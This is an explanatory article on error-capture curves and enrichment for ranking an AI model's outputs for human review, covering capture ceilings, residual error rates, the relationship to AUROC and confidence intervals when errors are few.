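# Error-capture and enrichment curves: how many of an AI model's mistakes a reviewed fraction contains

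## What an error-capture curve shows and how to draw one

An error-capture curve shows what share of an AI model's mistakes people would come across if they checked its outputs in order of estimated risk, riskiest first. The horizontal axis shows the fraction of outputs checked, and the vertical axis shows the share of all mistakes in that fraction. Readers can also use the graph to find the enrichment, which compares the number of mistakes in the reviewed fraction with the number a random selection of the same size would contain.

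People need an error-capture curve when a model produces more outputs than they can check. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, describe newsrooms and investigators who run automated detectors over suspect video and can review only a few of the clips themselves. If a detector is wrong about 5% of clips, they still don't know which ones. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) addresses the same lack of review time in financial question answering. It reports the share of wrong answers that reviewers would see if they could check 10% to 30% of all answers.

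A case is one output that a person can review, such as an answer, a diagnosis or a translated passage. The base error rate, π, is the fraction of all cases in which the model is wrong. The review budget, b, is the fraction of cases that people can check. An error-risk score is any number that ranks cases by how likely the model's output is to be wrong, and reviewers check the highest-risk cases first.

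The score can come from almost any source. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, ask a language model whether an answer is correct and derive one score from the probability it gives to "yes" and another from the model's internal activity at that moment. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) scores English translations of Pali texts by combining three measures, including how novel the source passage is and how much a translation differs from other translations of it. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *From Bounding Boxes to Visual Reasoning*, built a tool for labelling flowcharts and screenshots, and their score is an estimated probability that a label is defective. The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so a score does not have to be a true probability of error. Multiplying every score by 100, for example, would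 send the same cases to review.

The model's outputs stay fixed and only the ranking varies, so any difference between two curves comes from the ordering. Bernardino and Aparicio freeze their classifier's labels for this reason. A change to the model can make it more accurate and still leave reviewers with a worse queue. A new score can also move more errors to the front without changing any output.

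### Drawing the curve

The procedure needs a set of cases and a score for each.

1. Label every case right or wrong.
2. Sort the cases by error-risk score, highest first.
3. Go down the list and keep a running count of the errors.
4. Divide each running count by the total number of errors. The result is the capture at that point in the list.
5. Plot capture against the fraction of the list covered so far.
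6. Add two lines for comparison. A diagonal from 0% to 100% shows what random review would capture on average, since a random tenth of the cases contains about a tenth of the errors. The perfect-ranking line puts every error ahead of every correct case, so it climbs as steeply as possible until it has all the errors and then runs flat.

Choosing among cases with tied scores at the cutoff requires a rule, such as a random draw. If the set contains no errors, capture is undefined because step 4 divides by zero.

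Labelling the cases is most of the work in drawing the curve. The labels have to cover even the low-ranked cases that nobody would review in practice, so analysts usually draw the curve on a test set with known answers. They also have to decide what counts as an error. In the Pali study, a panel of language models labelled the errors and separated major ones from minor ones. Reviewing the riskiest 20% of that corpus would capture an estimated 40.0% of the major errors but 30.5% of errors of any kind. By these estimates, the same ranking captures twice as many major errors as random review would, but only about one and a half times as many errors of any kind.

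### One example in full

Take a model that has produced 10,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, so that π is 1%. Staff can review 500 outputs, a budget of 5%. The 500 with the highest risk scores contain 40 of the errors. Four numbers follow:

- Capture, C(b), is the share of all the model's errors that lie within the reviewed fraction: 40/100, or 40%. Another name for it is error recall at the budget.
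- Enrichment, E(b), is capture divided by budget: 40%/5%, or 8.
- Precision is the share of reviewed cases that are errors: 40/500, or 8%. It equals π × E(b), here 1% × 8.
- The residual error rate is the error rate among the cases left unreviewed: 60/9,500, or 0.63%.

A capture rate of 40% means that, at this level of staffing, six in ten errors never reach a reviewer. The percentage alone doesn't show how many errors that is, which would be 60 for a model with 100 errors and 600 for a model with 1,000.

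An enrichment of 8 measures how much the ranking improves on random selection. A random 500 cases would contain about five errors, while the 500 top-ranked cases contain 40 and take the same time to review. Review still misses most of the errors here, but a manager told only that it is "eight times better than random" could easily suppose that it catches most of them.

Reviewers will notice the precision. Of the 500 outputs they open, 460 are fine, so they read 12 or 13 for every error. Precision is useful for planning the work and warning people what to expect, but it gives no information about the errors outside the queue.

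The residual error rate matters most to people who receive unchecked outputs. Random review would have left it at about 1%, so the ranking has lowered it by a little over a third. The same 40 errors account for both this reduction and the eightfold enrichment, which sounds like a much larger improvement.

A "residual" error rate can be a share of all outputs or of only the unreviewed ones, so the denominator needs checking. If reviewers correct all 40 errors, 60 remain among 10,000 outputs, which is 0.60% of the whole set or 0.63% of the unreviewed part. These figures are close because the budget is small, but at a budget of 50% the first would be half the second. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), clinicians check a language model's decisions about patients' lines of therapy. The paper plots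 both the error across the whole cohort, using the clinician's answer for each reviewed patient, and the error among patients not yet reviewed.

All four numbers treat trivial and dangerous errors alike, unless the labelling in step 1 has separated them. They also show only whether an error entered the queue. Bernardino and Aparicio state that capture does not measure whether reviewers correct the errors or how much time they save.

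The example also shows why the outputs have to stay fixed. Suppose a second model makes only 50 errors on the same 10,000 tasks, and the top 500 outputs by its score contain 20% of them. Its capture is half that of the first model, and its enrichment is 4 instead of 8, but it leaves 40 errors unreviewed where the first model leaves 60. Choosing the model with the higher capture would therefore leave more errors unreviewed.

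One budget gives one point on the curve. The table continues the example with invented counts for other budgets.

| Cases reviewed | Errors among them | Capture | Enrichment | Precision | Residual error rate | Enrichment of the newly added cases alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 12 | 12% | 12 | 12% | 0.89% | 12 |
| 500 (5%) | 40 | 40% | 8 | 8% | 0.63% | 7 |
| 1,000 (10%) | 55 | 55% | 5.5 | 5.5% | 0.50% | 3 |
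| 2,000 (20%) | 72 | 72% | 3.6 | 3.6% | 0.35% | 1.7 |
| 5,000 (50%) | 92 | 92% | 1.84 | 1.84% | 0.16% | 0.67 |
| 10,000 (100%) | 100 | 100% | 1 | 1% | none left | 0.16 |

On a graph, the capture column rises steeply at first and then flattens. The line for a perfect ranking would reach 100% after the first 100 cases. All rankings end at 100%, because once a team has reviewed every case, the reviewed set contains every error regardless of order.

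*Lift Up and Act! Classifier Performance in Resource-Constrained Applications* (Shmueli, 2019) describes two uses for this kind of curve. An analyst with a fixed budget reads upward from that budget to compare scores, while one with a flexible budget looks for a sensible place to stop. In the line-of-therapy study, the stopping point was an error of 5% across the whole cohort of 136 patients. The study's own selection method reached that point after 63 patients, while ranking by the language model's confidence took 84 on average and random order took 112.

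AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, describes the ranking as a whole. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct case, with ties counted as half. Random ordering gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. *ShiftGuard* (2026) states the convention that the wrong prediction is the "positive" class, which is easy to get backwards because many papers rank by confidence instead of risk. Gulati and Wunder, for example, give higher scores to answers more likely to be right, so reviewers start from the bottom and a pair counts when the correct answer scores higher. The resulting AUROC is the same. AUROC does not depend on the review budget. As Shmueli points out, swapping cases below the cutoff can change it without changing which cases the reviewers see.

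### Cumulative enrichment and the enrichment of one slice

The enrichment defined above is cumulative, covering every case from the top of the list down to the budget. The last column of the table covers only the cases added since the previous row, and the two figures soon diverge. At a budget of 50%, cumulative enrichment is still 1.84, well above chance, because of the errors already found near the top of the list. But the 3,000 cases added between budgets of 20% and 50% contain 20 errors, a rate of 0.67%, which is lower than the rate in the whole set.

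*Estimating Campaign Benefits and Modeling Lift* (Piatetsky-Shapiro and Masand, 1999) shows the same thing in a table of real direct-marketing data. The list has 150,616 records, of which 2,046 are customers the company wants to reach. The top 5% contains 448 of them, an enrichment of 4.38. The top 10% contains 708, or 34.6%, an enrichment of 3.46. The second 5% alone adds 260 in 7,531 records, about 2.5 times the overall rate, and a manager deciding whether to extend the budget from 5% to 10% should use this figure.

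*Is it worth it?* (Klubička, Salton and Kelleher, 2018) ranks 2,091 verb-noun pairs so that a paid annotator can pick out the 414 idioms among them. It divides the list into deciles, each a tenth of the cases, and defines a decile's gain as the number of idioms in it divided by the number in the whole list. Adding up the gains from the top decile down gives cumulative gain, which is the same as capture. One of the paper's three models put 394 idioms in the first two deciles and only eight in the third. Cumulative enrichment at 30% is then about 3.2, while the third decile alone has an enrichment of about 0.2. Deciding whether those eight idioms are worth another $8.30 of annotation requires the third decile's figure, because the cumulative one doesn't show how few idioms that decile adds.

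Charts do not always make clear whether they show cumulative enrichment or the enrichment of each decile on its own. Shmueli complains of "serious confusion" between gains, cumulative gains and lift, in papers and in software, and the "decile lift chart" in that article plots cumulative values at each tenth of the list. A quick test is to look at the last bar. Cumulative enrichment always ends at exactly 1, because the last value compares the whole list's error rate with itself. With a useful score, the last decile on its own should fall well below 1.

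### The fraction actually reviewed

Budgets come in round percentages and cases come in whole numbers. Zhang and colleagues work out what happens with 23 cases and a nominal budget of 10%. A tenth of 23 is 2.3, their rule rounds up, and so people review three cases. The realised budget is 3/23, or about 13.0%, and they always divide by that fraction. Their formula, which calls enrichment "lift", is

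lift = (errors found / all errors) / (cases reviewed / all cases).

Rearranging the four counts gives a second form,

lift = (errors found / cases reviewed) / (all errors / all cases),

which is precision divided by the base error rate.

Suppose that four of the 23 cases are errors and two of them are among the three reviewed, so capture is 50%. Dividing capture by the realised 13.0% gives an enrichment of 3.8, as does dividing precision by the base error rate (2/3 divided by 4/23). Dividing capture by the nominal 10% wrongly gives 5, so the two calculations disagree. It would also make a worthless ranking appear 1.3 times as good as chance, because three cases drawn at random contain 13% of the errors on average.

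Rounding has less effect as the number of cases grows. Bernardino and Aparicio also round up, but their groups contain 1,006 cases, so a 10% budget means reviewing 101 cases, or 10.04% of the group. Rounding matters for small test sets and for large ones that an analyst has divided into small subgroups.

### Where the curve comes from, and its other names

Direct marketers used these measures before they were applied to AI oversight. They also had a long list and a limited budget, but they were looking for customers likely to buy or to leave. Piatetsky-Shapiro and Masand already called lift a common measure in 1999, and computed it in both of the ways just given. Machine learning researchers used it much less. Shmueli reproduces a count of papers published between 2000 and May 2019 in which 98 items in the ACM Digital Library, a large computing archive, used gains or lift, compared with 57,310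 that used other measures of classifier performance.

Chemists arrived at the same graph through drug screening, where a program scores a library of compounds and the laboratory tests the most promising. In *Confidence bands and hypothesis tests for hit enrichment curves*, Ash and Hughes-Oliver (2022) plot the share of active compounds found against the fraction tested, together with a random line and an ideal one. Their demonstration set has 85 active compounds, 2.65% of the total, so the ideal line reaches 100% after 85 tests. Chemists care about the far left of the graph, often testing fractions below 10% and sometimes below 0.1%, because a modern library can contain millions of compounds. They call enrichment at a chosen point the enrichment factor, which Truchon and Bayly (2007), in *Evaluating Virtual Screening Methods*, list among the metrics then in use. Some definitions, such as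 the one in *Structure-Based Virtual Screening*, set the cutoff as a fraction of the library, while *Advancements in Ligand-Based Virtual Screening* sets it at the top 100 compounds.

| Reviewing AI outputs | Direct marketing | Drug screening |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Target customer | Active compound, or hit |
| Error-capture curve | Cumulative gains chart | Hit enrichment curve, accumulation curve, percent captured response curve |
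| Capture | Cumulative gains, as a percentage | Recall |
| Enrichment | Lift | Enrichment factor |
| Review budget | Share of the list targeted | Testing fraction |

The same mathematics applies to AI errors, but the consequences of missing one are different. A company that never contacts a customer loses a sale, and one that never tests a compound loses an opportunity, but an AI model's unreviewed error goes out to someone who may rely on it. That is a good reason to report the residual error rate next to enrichment, which marketers had little need to do.

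Researchers who study selective prediction, in which a model answers only when it is confident enough, start from the most confident end of the list. They use the risk-coverage curve, which *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) credits to El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010. It plots risk, the residual error rate among the predictions kept, against coverage, the fraction kept (1 − b). *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses it for cervical smears, keeping the most confident predictions and deferring the rest. The 10,000-case example would appear as a risk of 0.63% at a coverage of 95%. Random deferral gives a flat line at the base error rate, which corresponds to the diagonal on an error-capture curve. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes that the area under a risk-coverage curve depends on the model's base error rate as well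 as on the quality of the ranking, so a more accurate model can have the lower, better-looking curve even when its score sorts errors less well.

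## How capture, enrichment and precision depend on the budget and the error rate

Capture, enrichment and precision depend on the review budget, the base error rate and the quality of the ranking. The area under a risk-coverage curve also depends on the last two. Most of the dependence on budget and error rate follows from counting, so it holds for any model and any error-risk score.

### The best that any ranking could do

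Suppose a model has produced N outputs, of which πN are wrong, and reviewers have time for bN of them. The reviewed cases cannot include more errors than there are reviewed cases, or more errors than the model made. Reviewers therefore find at most the smaller of bN and πN errors. Dividing by the total number of errors, πN, gives the ceiling on capture:

C(b) ≤ min(1, b/π).

Dividing by b gives the ceiling on enrichment:

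E(b) ≤ min(1/b, 1/π).

A perfect ranking reaches both. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (Tasche, 2009) proves this for lenders, who rank borrowers by their risk of default and call the same curve a cumulative accuracy profile. The perfect profile rises in a straight line with slope 1/π until the budget b equals the default rate π, then stays at 100%. In drug screening, *Open-source platform to benchmark fingerprints for ligand-based virtual screening* gives the matching rule for enrichment, with a maximum of 1/b if the budget is at least the share π of active compounds and 1/π if it is smaller.

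The table gives both ceilings, capture first and enrichment second.

| Base error rate | Budget 1% | Budget 5% | Budget 10% | Budget 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100%, 100 | 100%, 20 | 100%, 10 | 100%, 5 |
| 5% | 20%, 20 | 100%, 20 | 100%, 10 | 100%, 5 |
| 20% | 5%, 5 | 25%, 5 | 50%, 5 | 100%, 5 |
| 40% | 2.5%, 2.5 | 12.5%, 2.5 | 25%, 2.5 | 50%, 2.5 |

When the budget b is smaller than the base error rate π, even a perfect ranking misses errors, because there are more errors than reviewers can check. When the budget is larger, reviewers also have to check some correct outputs, so precision cannot exceed π/b.

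An enrichment of 2 can therefore be close to the best possible result or far from it. With a budget of 10%, reviewers open 1,000 of 10,000 cases. If the model is wrong 40% of the time, an enrichment of 2 means that 800 of those 1,000 cases are errors, and with a perfect ranking all 1,000 would have been. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, the same enrichment means that reviewers find 20 errors, and with a perfect ranking they would have found all 100. Capture is 20% in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them either.

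Lopes, dos Santos and colleagues (2017) call this a "saturation effect" in *The power metric*. Once hits fill the top of the list, enrichment cannot rise further and stops distinguishing good rankings from excellent ones. One remedy they discuss is the relative enrichment factor, which is the number of hits found as a percentage of the largest number possible at that cutoff. In the example, it is 80 for the model that is wrong 40% of the time and 20 for the other.

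The relative factor equals precision (as a percentage) when the budget is smaller than the base error rate, and capture when it is larger. Its value under random review varies. Reviewing 1,000 random cases would give a factor of 40 in the first population and 10 in the second, so the relative factor should also be reported with its random baseline.

### Errors left unreviewed

Reviewers capture C × πN errors. That leaves (1 − C) × πN errors among the (1 − b) × N cases that nobody has opened, and dividing one by the other gives

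residual error rate = π(1 − C)/(1 − b).

In the earlier 10,000-case example, this is 1% × 0.60/0.95, or 0.63%.

Gulati and Wunder prove this identity and describe its consequences for reporting results. All scores compared on one test set at one budget share the same π and b, so capture and the residual error rate determine each other exactly. A paper that reports both higher capture and a lower residual error rate for its new score is therefore reporting the same finding twice.

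At budget b and error rate π, a score whose capture is higher than another's by ΔC leaves a residual error rate that is lower by π/(1 − b) × ΔC. The same gain in capture therefore removes more errors where errors are common. In Gulati and Wunder's experiments at a 5% budget, a gain of 22.5 percentage points lowered the residual rate by 1.44 points where the model was wrong 6.1% of the time, while a gain of 10.7 points lowered it by 2.01 points where the model was wrong 17.8% of the time. They advise comparing such reductions only between scores on the same population.

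The error rate among unreviewed cases falls by a proportion (C − b)/(1 − b) of the starting rate, which doesn't depend on π. An enrichment of 2 at a 10% budget therefore lowers the rate by 11% in any population. For the model that is wrong 40% of the time, the rate falls to 35.6%, and for the one that is wrong 1% of the time, it falls to 0.89%.

A small review budget can account for some of the errors left in the unchecked outputs. When the budget b is smaller than the error rate π, even a perfect ranking leaves a residual error rate of (π − b)/(1 − b). For the first model this is 33.3%, compared with the 35.6% that reviewers reached. A better score could therefore lower the residual error rate by at most about 2.3 percentage points. A larger reduction would require more reviewers or a better model.

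### From the ROC curve to the capture curve

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate (TPR) on the vertical axis against the false positive rate (FPR) on the horizontal axis as the cutoff moves down the ranked list. The area under this curve is the AUROC. TPR is the share of all errors that fall above the cutoff, which is the same as capture. FPR is the share of all correct outputs that fall above the cutoff.

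The ROC curve plots the share of errors reviewed against the share of correct outputs reviewed. Each share has its own denominator, so changing the mix of errors and correct outputs doesn't change the ROC curve, provided that the scores within each group keep the same distribution, but it does change the capture curve. Vuk and Curk (2006), in *ROC Curve, Lift Chart and Calibration Plot*, draw the same contrast between the ROC curve and the lift chart.

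Counting the cases above the cutoff connects the two curves. Errors above the cutoff make up π × TPR of all cases, and correct outputs above it make up (1 − π) × FPR. Together they fill the budget:

b = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR.

A point on the ROC curve has the same height on the capture curve, and this equation gives its new horizontal position. Two points equally far above the ROC diagonal can have very different budgets and enrichments. Lopes and colleagues give an example with 10,000 compounds, 100 of them active, and two methods whose TPR exceeds their FPR by 50 percentage points. The first has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 40%, so it selects 90 active compounds and 3,960 inactive ones, for a budget of 40.5% and an enrichment of 2.2. The second has a TPR of 51% and an FPR of 1%, so it selects 51 active compounds and 99 inactive ones, for a budget of 1.5% and an enrichment of 34.

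The equation also shows how capture would change if the base error rate changed. This effect can be derived from Tasche's 2009 formula for the cumulative accuracy profile, which includes the base rate as a variable, although Shmueli wrote in 2019 that no theoretical derivation existed and used resampling instead. The data came from a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing, in which 11.7% of customers had accepted an offer. Shmueli drew 50 samples of 5,000 customers at each of three acceptance rates, 5%, 11.7% and 20%, and ranked them all with the same model. At small budgets, lift was highest in the samples with a 5% acceptance rate.

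Holding the cutoff fixed while errors become rarer shows why Shmueli's result holds. If the cutoff selects a larger share of the errors than of the correct outputs, replacing some errors with correct outputs leaves fewer cases above it than the budget allows. Reviewers can then go further down the list and catch errors they would otherwise have missed. Under that condition, capture at a fixed budget rises or stays level as errors become rarer.

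These results depend on the strong assumption that the score distributions for errors and for correct outputs stay the same as the error rate changes. When the error rate falls because the model has improved, the errors that disappear may be the ones that were easiest to spot. The old ROC curve would then overstate how well the scores separate the remaining errors from correct outputs.

### One score at three error rates

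A worked example needs a shape for the scores. Suppose that the risk scores of correct outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that those of errors follow the same distribution moved up by a distance δ. Draw one error and one correct output at random. The difference between their scores is normal with mean δ and standard deviation √2, so the error has the higher score with probability

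AUROC = Φ(δ/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.90 requires a δ of about 1.81.

For a cutoff at score t, the TPR is Φ(δ − t) and the FPR is Φ(−t). With a budget of 10%, t has to satisfy

π × Φ(1.81 − t) + (1 − π) × Φ(−t) = 0.10.

Tasche notes that nobody has a closed formula for this step, so a computer has to search for t. The table gives the results for three base error rates, with counts per 10,000 outputs.

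| | π = 20% | π = 5% | π = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff t | 2.03 | 1.46 | 1.32 |
| Capture (ceiling) | 41% (50%) | 64% (100%) | 69% (100%) |
| Enrichment (ceiling) | 4.1 (5) | 6.4 (10) | 6.9 (10) |
| Precision | 83% | 32% | 7% |
| Residual error rate | 13.0% | 2.0% | 0.34% |
| Errors found among 1,000 reviewed | 830 | 318 | 69 |
| Errors missed | 1,170 | 182 | 31 |

The score separates errors from correct outputs equally well in all three columns. When 1% of outputs are wrong, it seems to work best if judged by enrichment but worst if judged by precision. Reviewers would find an error in one of every 14 or 15 cases they checked at that error rate, compared with five of every six when 20% of outputs are wrong.

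The first column has the lowest capture but is the closest to its maximum possible capture. Reviewers miss 1,170 errors there, and would miss at least 1,000 with any ranking, because the model made 2,000 errors and reviewers can open only 1,000 cases. In the last column, they miss 31 errors, all of which a perfect ranking would have found.

If errors become rarer still, capture and enrichment hardly change. Almost all the reviewed outputs are then correct, so the FPR approaches 10%, and capture approaches the TPR at that point on the ROC curve, about 70%. Enrichment levels off at about 7.0, but precision keeps falling in proportion to π, to about 0.7% when one output in 1,000 is wrong.

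The same score's enrichment would look poor on a test set in which half the outputs were errors. At a 10% budget it would be only 1.96, even though the maximum possible would be 2 and the score's precision would be 98%.

### What AUROC averages

In this example, AUROC and the base error rate were enough to determine the whole capture curve, but only because both groups of scores were normal with equal variance. Without such an assumption they determine only the curve's average height:

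average of C(b) over all budgets from 0 to 100% = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC.

This follows from setting the budget at random, by picking a random case and reviewing everything ranked above it. Average capture is then the probability that a randomly chosen error ranks above a randomly chosen case. That case is an error with probability π, and each of the two errors is equally likely to rank first, which contributes π/2. The case is a correct output with probability 1 − π, and the probability that the error ranks above it is the AUROC, which contributes (1 − π) × AUROC.

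Vuk and Curk published an equivalent formula in 2006 for a lift chart that plots counts instead of shares. Gulati and Wunder give a proof that allows for tied scores. They also show that averaging over the N possible budgets in a real list adds exactly 1/(2N). For the three base error rates in the table, average capture is 82%, 88% and 89.6%.

This average gives a budget of 80% as much weight as one of 5%, although few teams that need a ranking could review 80% of their cases. Two scores can therefore have the same AUROC and perform very differently at the budget a team actually has. Take 10,000 outputs with 100 errors, and two invented scores:

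- Score A puts 60 errors in the top 500 cases and scatters the other 40 evenly through the remaining 9,500.
- Score B scatters all 100 errors evenly through the top 4,500 cases and leaves none below.

Scores A and B have exactly the same AUROC, which rounds to 0.78. At a 5% budget, score A captures 60% of the errors and score B captures 11%. At a 45% budget, score B captures every error and score A captures 77%. A team that can review one output in 20 should choose A, but it couldn't tell this from AUROC alone.

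A ranking with a higher AUROC can have lower capture at the budget that matters. Shmueli gives an example with 24 cases, 12 of them positive. The first ranking has an AUROC of 0.938, and its top six cases are all positive. Shmueli then moves one positive from sixth place to eighth and another from sixteenth to twelfth. AUROC rises to 0.951, because the second move puts more positive-negative pairs in the right order than the first puts in the wrong order. But a team with time for six cases now finds five positives instead of six. In Gulati and Wunder's experiments, one score had a slightly lower AUROC than another but captured nine percentage points more of the errors at a 5% budget.

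*Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* disputes this as a reason to prefer measures taken at the top of the list, calling such complaints about AUROC "misinformed". It concedes that a single AUROC may mislead about early performance, for instance when most of the curve's rise comes in the middle of the list. But AUROC is statistically steadier because it uses all the data, and averaged ROC curves tend to have a standard shape. The paper argues that AUROC, when averaged over many drug targets, predicts early enrichment better than measures designed for that purpose.

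That argument applies to choosing a method for general use. A team with one model, one stream of outputs and a fixed number of reviewers has a single curve, which may not have the standard shape. The team needs to know the capture at its own budget, even though an estimate from a small sample of errors may be inaccurate.

### What the slope means

Suppose that reviewers reach the end of their budget and then get a little more time. They open a further Δb of the cases, and capture rises by ΔC. They have found ΔC × πN more errors in Δb × N more cases, so the error rate among the new cases is

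π × ΔC/Δb,

which is the base error rate times the slope of the capture curve. The slope is therefore the same thing as the enrichment of one slice, which was 3 for the second 5% of cases in the earlier 10,000-case example.

Lenders have long used this relationship. Burakov (2026), in *The Gini-Bayes Connection*, traces it to a report that Falkenstein, Boral and Carty wrote for the rating agency Moody's in 2000 about a default model. Burakov shows that the relationship is Bayes' theorem in another form. The slope is the probability that an error falls in a given slice divided by the probability that any case does. This ratio equals the error rate in the slice divided by the base error rate, by Bayes' theorem.

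In Burakov's example, 20 of 115 borrowers default, and the borrowers are split into five risk bands. The riskiest band has 10 borrowers and five defaulters, so it takes up 8.7% of the list and captures 25% of the defaults. The capture curve's slope over this band is 2.875, and multiplying that by the overall default rate of 17.4% gives the band's default rate, 50%. The next band also has five defaulters but 20 borrowers, so its slope is half as large and its default rate is 25%.

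In the three-column table, precision is much higher than the error rate just below the cutoff. At base error rates of 20%, 5% and 1%, precision is 83%, 32% and 7%, while the model would be wrong on about 66%, 13% and 2.1% of the next few cases. The error rate just below the cutoff is the figure to weigh against the costs of reviewing a case and of missing an error.

Where the slope equals 1, the next cases are wrong as often as the average case. For a score whose slope falls steadily, this is also where the capture curve lies furthest above the diagonal. The slope cannot exceed 1/π, since no slice can have an error rate above 100%. A capture curve steeper than that was computed incorrectly, perhaps because the budget and the error count come from different sets of cases.

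### Misreadings the arithmetic rules out

A common mistake is to compare enrichment figures from populations with different error rates. The same problem arises in drug research. In *An Improved Metric and Benchmark for Assessing the Performance of Virtual Screening*, Brocidiacono, Popov and Tropsha (2024) point out that DUD-E, a widely used collection of test sets, has on average 61 presumed inactive compounds for each active one, which limits enrichment to about 62. They estimate that a screening program would need an enrichment of around 1,000 to match laboratory tests of very large compound libraries, so DUD-E cannot show whether a program reaches that level.

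Their solution is to write enrichment as the share of active compounds above the cutoff divided by the share of all compounds above it. A researcher can estimate the first share from a set of known active compounds and the second from a separate random sample, so the proportion of actives in the test set no longer matters. The maximum enrichment becomes 1/b, as in a real library where actives are very rare.

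When Brocidiacono and colleagues reanalysed published DUD-E results for eight scoring methods, the two formulas gave similar values at a 1% cutoff. At 0.1%, the best method's median enrichment was 42 by the usual formula and 77 by the new one. The same approach could work for AI errors, but only if the known errors resembled the ones the model makes in use. A collection of errors that people had found easy to notice would probably inflate the score.

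When errors are rare, precision can be low even if enrichment is high. *Reply to the comment made by Šicho, Vorśilák and Svozil* (De Winter and Lopes, 2018) shows that every enrichment-type measure is related to precision through the base rate, which can be very small. If one output in 10,000 is wrong, an enrichment of 100 gives a precision of 1%, so reviewers would read 99 correct outputs for every error. When errors are common, even random review has high precision. If 80% of outputs are wrong, a score with a precision of 83% is only slightly better than random selection.

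Capture is hard to interpret without knowing the review budget. When the budget exceeds the share of outputs that are correct, even the worst possible ranking must capture some errors, because reviewers run out of correct outputs to open. For example, if 40% of outputs are wrong and the budget is 70%, the reviewed cases must include at least a quarter of the errors.

None of this can show whether a real score ranks well. Tasche proves that any smooth curve rising from 0% to 100% is the capture curve of some possible score if its slope is always positive and never above 1/π, where π is the error rate. Such a curve can lie close to the perfect line, close to the diagonal, or below the diagonal, which is worse than random review.

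The probabilities a model assigns to its own outputs are enough to draw a capture curve without any labels, by counting an output with a 30% risk of error as 0.3 of an error, but the curve is only a forecast. Burakov compares two hypothetical models that rank borrowers identically, with an actual AUROC of about 0.80. The first model's probabilities imply an AUROC of about 0.79, while the second model is overconfident and its probabilities imply 0.89. Identifying the overconfident model requires data on which borrowers defaulted.

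## How sure a curve can be when there are few errors

Even when every label is right, a measured capture curve is an estimate from a sample. Testing the same model on a second set of cases would produce different errors and a somewhat different curve. How much the curves differ depends mainly on the number of errors in each test set, and much less on the number of cases.

If a model makes 10 errors in 2,000 labelled cases, its base error rate is 0.5%. If 7 of those errors are among the 200 riskiest cases, capture at a 10% budget is 70% and enrichment is 7. Capture is a proportion of the 10 errors, not the 2,000 cases, so one error more or less among those 200 would change it by ten percentage points.

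A 95% confidence interval is a range that comes from a method whose ranges include the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. For capture, the Wilson interval works well. If k of the n errors are in the reviewed fraction, it is

(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)/(n + z²),

with z = 1.96. The effect is roughly that of adding four invented errors, two captured and two missed, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. For 7 errors out of 10, the interval runs from about 40% to 89%. Dividing both ends by the budget gives an enrichment of about 4 to 9. The ranking is clearly better than chance, but the data can't show whether it misses a tenth of the errors or more than half of them.

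Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, stresses that each measure has its own sample size. For recall, and so for capture, it is the number of true errors. For precision, it is the number of reviewed cases. Here, seven of the 200 reviewed cases are errors, so precision is 3.5%. With so few errors, the Wilson interval is still wide relative to that estimate, running from 1.7% to 7.0%.

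The Wald interval, the textbook alternative, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and it fails badly in small samples. If all ten errors had been in the queue, the Wald interval would have had no width, as if capture were certain to be 100%, while the Wilson interval would have run from 72% to 100%. In Anglin's simulations with fewer than 50 positive cases and high true proportions, nominal 95% Wald intervals often included the true value less than 90% of the time, and occasionally 60% or less. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found intervals that were too narrow even with 100 data points, and a set of 2,000 cases with ten errors has only ten data points for estimating capture. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests of language models.

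### How many errors a test set needs

Suppose a team expects capture of about 70% and wants to know it to within ten points either way. The standard planning formula gives the number of errors as

n = 1.96² × C(1 − C)/h²,

where h is the margin. With C = 0.7 and h = 0.1, n is about 81. If the model is wrong 0.5% of the time, the team has to label about 16,200 cases to find 81 errors. Anglin reached nearly the same number, 78, with an interval that behaves better in small samples.

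Halving the margin takes about four times as many errors. For a margin of five points either way, Anglin gives 320 errors, or 64,000 cases at the same error rate. Higher capture takes fewer errors to measure with the same margin. At 90% capture, a margin of ten points takes 40 errors, although a team that plans for 90% and finds 70% will get a wider interval than it wanted.

The number of errors in a sample also varies by chance. A team that labels 16,200 cases could easily find 65 errors or 97. Labelling until the set contains enough errors would be safer than stopping at a fixed number of cases, provided that nobody looks at the capture figure when deciding to stop.

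### A cutoff that moves with the sample

The Wilson interval treats each error as an independent trial with the same chance of landing in the queue. This would be exactly right if reviewers opened every case above a fixed score. With a fixed budget, however, the cutoff score depends on the other cases in the sample, so it changes from sample to sample.

Ash and Hughes-Oliver (2021), in *Inference for Hit Enrichment Curves, with Applications to Drug Discovery*, build on a formula by Jiang and Zhao that accounts for this. If Λ is the error rate among cases right at the cutoff, the variance of estimated capture in a sample with n errors is approximately

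C(1 − C)/n × [1 − 2Λ + Λ²b(1 − b)/(πC(1 − C))].

The part before the bracket is the ordinary variance of a proportion. The second term in the bracket arises because the queue has a limited number of places. If a sample happens to contain extra high-scoring errors, they raise the cutoff and push other cases out. A fraction Λ of those cases are errors, so losing them offsets part of the gain. The last term reflects uncertainty in the cutoff, which moves cases in or out of the queue as it shifts. The more of those cases are errors, the more capture changes.

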